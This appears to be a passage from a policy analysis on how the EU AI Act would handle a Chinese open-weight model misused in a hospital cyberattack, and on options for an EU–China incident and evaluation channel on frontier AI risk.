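The AI Office first needs to establish whether the extra duties apply. A company that offers a model for download in the EU as part of its business is placing it on the market, even if the download is free. If the model's training passed the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, the company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it would. It should also have appointed a representative in the EU. The Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements, but not for systemic-risk models. If training used less computing, the Commission can still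 classify the model as systemic-risk based on its capabilities, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

The AI Act doesn't require the researchers to report their finding to anyone. The company doesn't have to report it as a serious incident either, because the Act limits that term to harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office may therefore first learn of the problem from a blog post, although the company must still assess and reduce the risk.

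Now suppose that criminals use the model to shut down a real hospital in Riga. A separate EU law on network security requires the hospital to send an early warning to the national cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours. Once the company learns that its model was involved, it has to inform the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice allows two days for an initial report on this kind of disruption, but no Chinese company was among the code's first signatories in August 2025. The company in Hangzhou may never find out, because the criminals ran the model on their own computers and the company has no record of what they asked it.

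The AI Office can download the model and repeat the test without anyone's permission. It can also ask for the company's results and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU. Withdrawal would make the model harder to find but would not delete the copies people already have. A fine might be difficult to collect from a company with no property in Europe.

At this point European officials would have several questions for Beijing:

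- Did the company test for this danger before release, and what did it find?
- Have Chinese authorities seen the model used in other attacks?
- Is the company about to publish a stronger version, and could it wait?
- Which engineer can explain how the model's safeguards failed?

Beijing would have some reason to answer, since the same weights could be used to attack a hospital in Chengdu. But Chinese rules from 2021 bar companies from sharing unpublished software flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. If the company's test records contained such flaws, it could not simply send the records to Brussels. EU law would also require the AI Office to have the confidentiality arrangement with China in place before passing on the company's trade secrets or another developer's confidential results.

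The process stops before it reaches those limits because no Chinese official has the job of answering the AI Office's questions. The office could write to the company's representative, ask the EU's embassy in Beijing to approach the foreign ministry, or raise the matter with the industry ministry at the next ICT Dialogue. None of these routes has a deadline for a reply. CNCERT might be the quickest contact, since it already exchanges technical warnings with foreign emergency teams. It could pass on the addresses of the computers used in the attack, but it has no known mandate to discuss with the EU whether the model should have been released.

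### Three possible designs

| | Incident contact line | Exchange on evaluation methods | Standing item in the digital dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Warn the other side and answer urgent questions | Compare ways to test models for agreed dangers | Let ministers review AI risk and give officials tasks |
| EU participants | AI Office, with the diplomatic service | AI Office and its scientific advisers | Commission vice-president |
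| Chinese participants | Cyberspace Administration, with the foreign ministry | Members of the AI safety network, with a regulator present | Vice-premier |
| Information shared | Which model, what happened, what help is needed | Test designs, scoring, harmless practice tasks | Policies and general concerns |
| Timing | At any hour, with regular test calls | A few meetings a year | Whenever the dialogue meets |
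| In the hospital case | Useful within hours of the attack | Useful beforehand, so that both trust the Tallinn test | Too slow |

Karson and Koh's proposal is a good starting point for the contact line. They want a voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies, that carries only technical facts. It would cover dangers both governments face, such as malfunctions, stolen models and criminal misuse, but not attacks that one government blames on the other. On the Chinese side, they suggest pairing the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, because diplomats can arrange contact but lack technical knowledge. The EU could pair its diplomatic service with the AI Office for the same reason.

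Their definition of an incident, a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, would need some widening. It covers the attack in Riga but probably not the discovery in Tallinn, when a warning could do the most good. They also provide for ordinary information sharing, and an EU–China line could use that lower category to share a finding about a model before anyone has used it to cause harm.

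MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange on evaluation, in which each side would explain how it tests for a short list of dangers and neither would promise to change its policy in return for a concession. The list includes help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They also want the exchange to cover the security of open-source models, without pressure on China to stop publishing them. European officials could easily adopt that condition, since many European companies use open models.

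A standing item in the digital dialogue would be the highest-level option but the least useful in practice, because the dialogue seldom meets and a vice-premier would not discuss technical details such as how to score a test. But ministers could give officials permission to talk, which those in both Brussels and Beijing would probably want before they answered a call from the other side.

The contact line and the evaluation exchange work best together, because people who meet a few times a year to compare tests will know whom to call and what the other person means by "serious". Ministers could approve both once, at a third digital dialogue or by letter, without staying involved afterwards. The Commission would need the Council's approval before signing a document with China, even a non-binding one, but probably not for two officials to exchange telephone numbers and working hours.

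### The objections

European security officials would worry most about leaks. If a message said that a model had found a certain weakness in hospital software, anyone who read it would know where to look. Chinese companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and many Western analysts suspect that the intelligence services can use those reports. The contact line could reduce this danger by sharing the model's name and the effect of an attack but not the method. There is also less to hide about a model with public weights, because Chinese testers can download it and find the same weakness. They can't do this with an unreleased European or American model, so the channel should exclude test results on such models unless the developer agrees.

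Reciprocity is harder to guarantee. The EU publishes its laws, guidance and many of its decisions, while Chinese officials might attend every meeting and say little. Beijing could also ask for something in return, such as easier access to Dutch chipmaking machines. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to believe they benefit, because neither would then withhold the channel as a bargaining chip. The EU could also agree to the channel for two years and renew it only if both sides had sent useful information. The EU would not need equal amounts, because far more Europeans use Chinese models than Chinese people use European ones, and it would gain from even a limited Chinese contribution.

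China has its own fear about reciprocity, that what it shares will be used against it. Bessent cited "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason to keep the American lead, and European politicians could use a warning from the channel in the same way. A rule that neither side publishes what it learns through the channel would reduce that risk, but not the risk of fines or bans under the AI Act.

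The United States might also object to a channel. Europeans depend heavily on American models, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut them off when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. If American officials thought Brussels was passing information about American models to Beijing, they might tell the EU less. But the United States has weakened its case for objecting by agreeing to an incident channel with China and planning to exchange testing methods. The EU could tell Washington in advance what its own channel with China would cover, and exclude American models from it. This would rule out some useful conversations, since an incident in Europe is at least as likely to involve an American model as a Chinese one.

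The strongest objection is that talks between the two sides would achieve nothing. The EU and China already have dozens of dialogues, and their data mechanism has done little for companies so far. Crisis lines also fail when relations are bad. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a mid-air collision near Hainan. A separate military line needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. China's cancellation of the digital dialogue suggests that an EU channel could also fail when relations are bad.

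A contact line is at least easy to test. One office can call the other every month at an unannounced time and record how long it takes to reach someone who understands the question. If nobody answers for three months, the EU will know that the line is useless and will have lost very little. A dialogue that issues a friendly press release each year is much harder to judge. The mid-level civilian officials who staff the line would also be less attractive targets for a political gesture than ministers, although a government could still order them not to answer.

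A channel could also help the EU and China avoid misreading an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, governments could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He was writing about the United States and China, but the same confusion could arise if software from a Chinese company began probing European power stations. The EU would have to decide within hours whether to accuse Beijing, and a reliable phone contact would be more useful than another joint declaration. On balance, there is a good case for a trial, provided that it starts with public models and costs little enough to abandon.

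### Who is asking for a channel?

No published EU–China summit text, digital dialogue account or trade statement proposes a channel on frontier AI risk. Jens Eskelund of the European Union Chamber of Commerce came fairly close in a September 2026 Beijing Review article, writing that the question was no longer whether the two sides should cooperate on AI but where and how. But he meant joint innovation and common standards, and did not ask for a channel on incidents.

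In 2023, von der Leyen proposed a worldwide expert panel, which would not have been a bilateral channel either.

The Hangzhou round table of 14 September 2026 brought together 37 delegates from the EU and Chinese economic and social councils to discuss three themes, human-centred AI, poverty and trade, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Luka Bogdan, from the civil society group on the European side, warned that if AI got out of control, the consequences would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage, Wang Ran reported. No published account of an EU–China summit or digital dialogue refers to loss of control so clearly.

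The delegates' practical suggestions were about other subjects. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, proposed cooperation on ageing populations, labour shortages, robotics and chip production, though cooperation on chips would conflict with European export controls. Neither report mentions a contact line or shared tests. However, the European Economic and Social Committee can send the Commission an opinion on its own initiative, so its members could turn the Hangzhou discussion into a recommendation.

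EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November. The European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) lists AI and support for Ukraine as the subjects, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) calls the meeting the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI. Much of the discussion was about money and independence. Costa wanted Europe to adopt AI faster and reduce critical dependencies, and von der Leyen spoke of seven very large computing centres and about €30 billion to develop them.

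The leaders also talked about safety. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, a topic he had left off the list of global problems he took to Beijing in July 2025. Xinhua's account mentions no plan to approach China, although a Chinese state agency would have had good reason to report one. Costa said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027, when the leaders could ask the Commission to explore a channel with Beijing.
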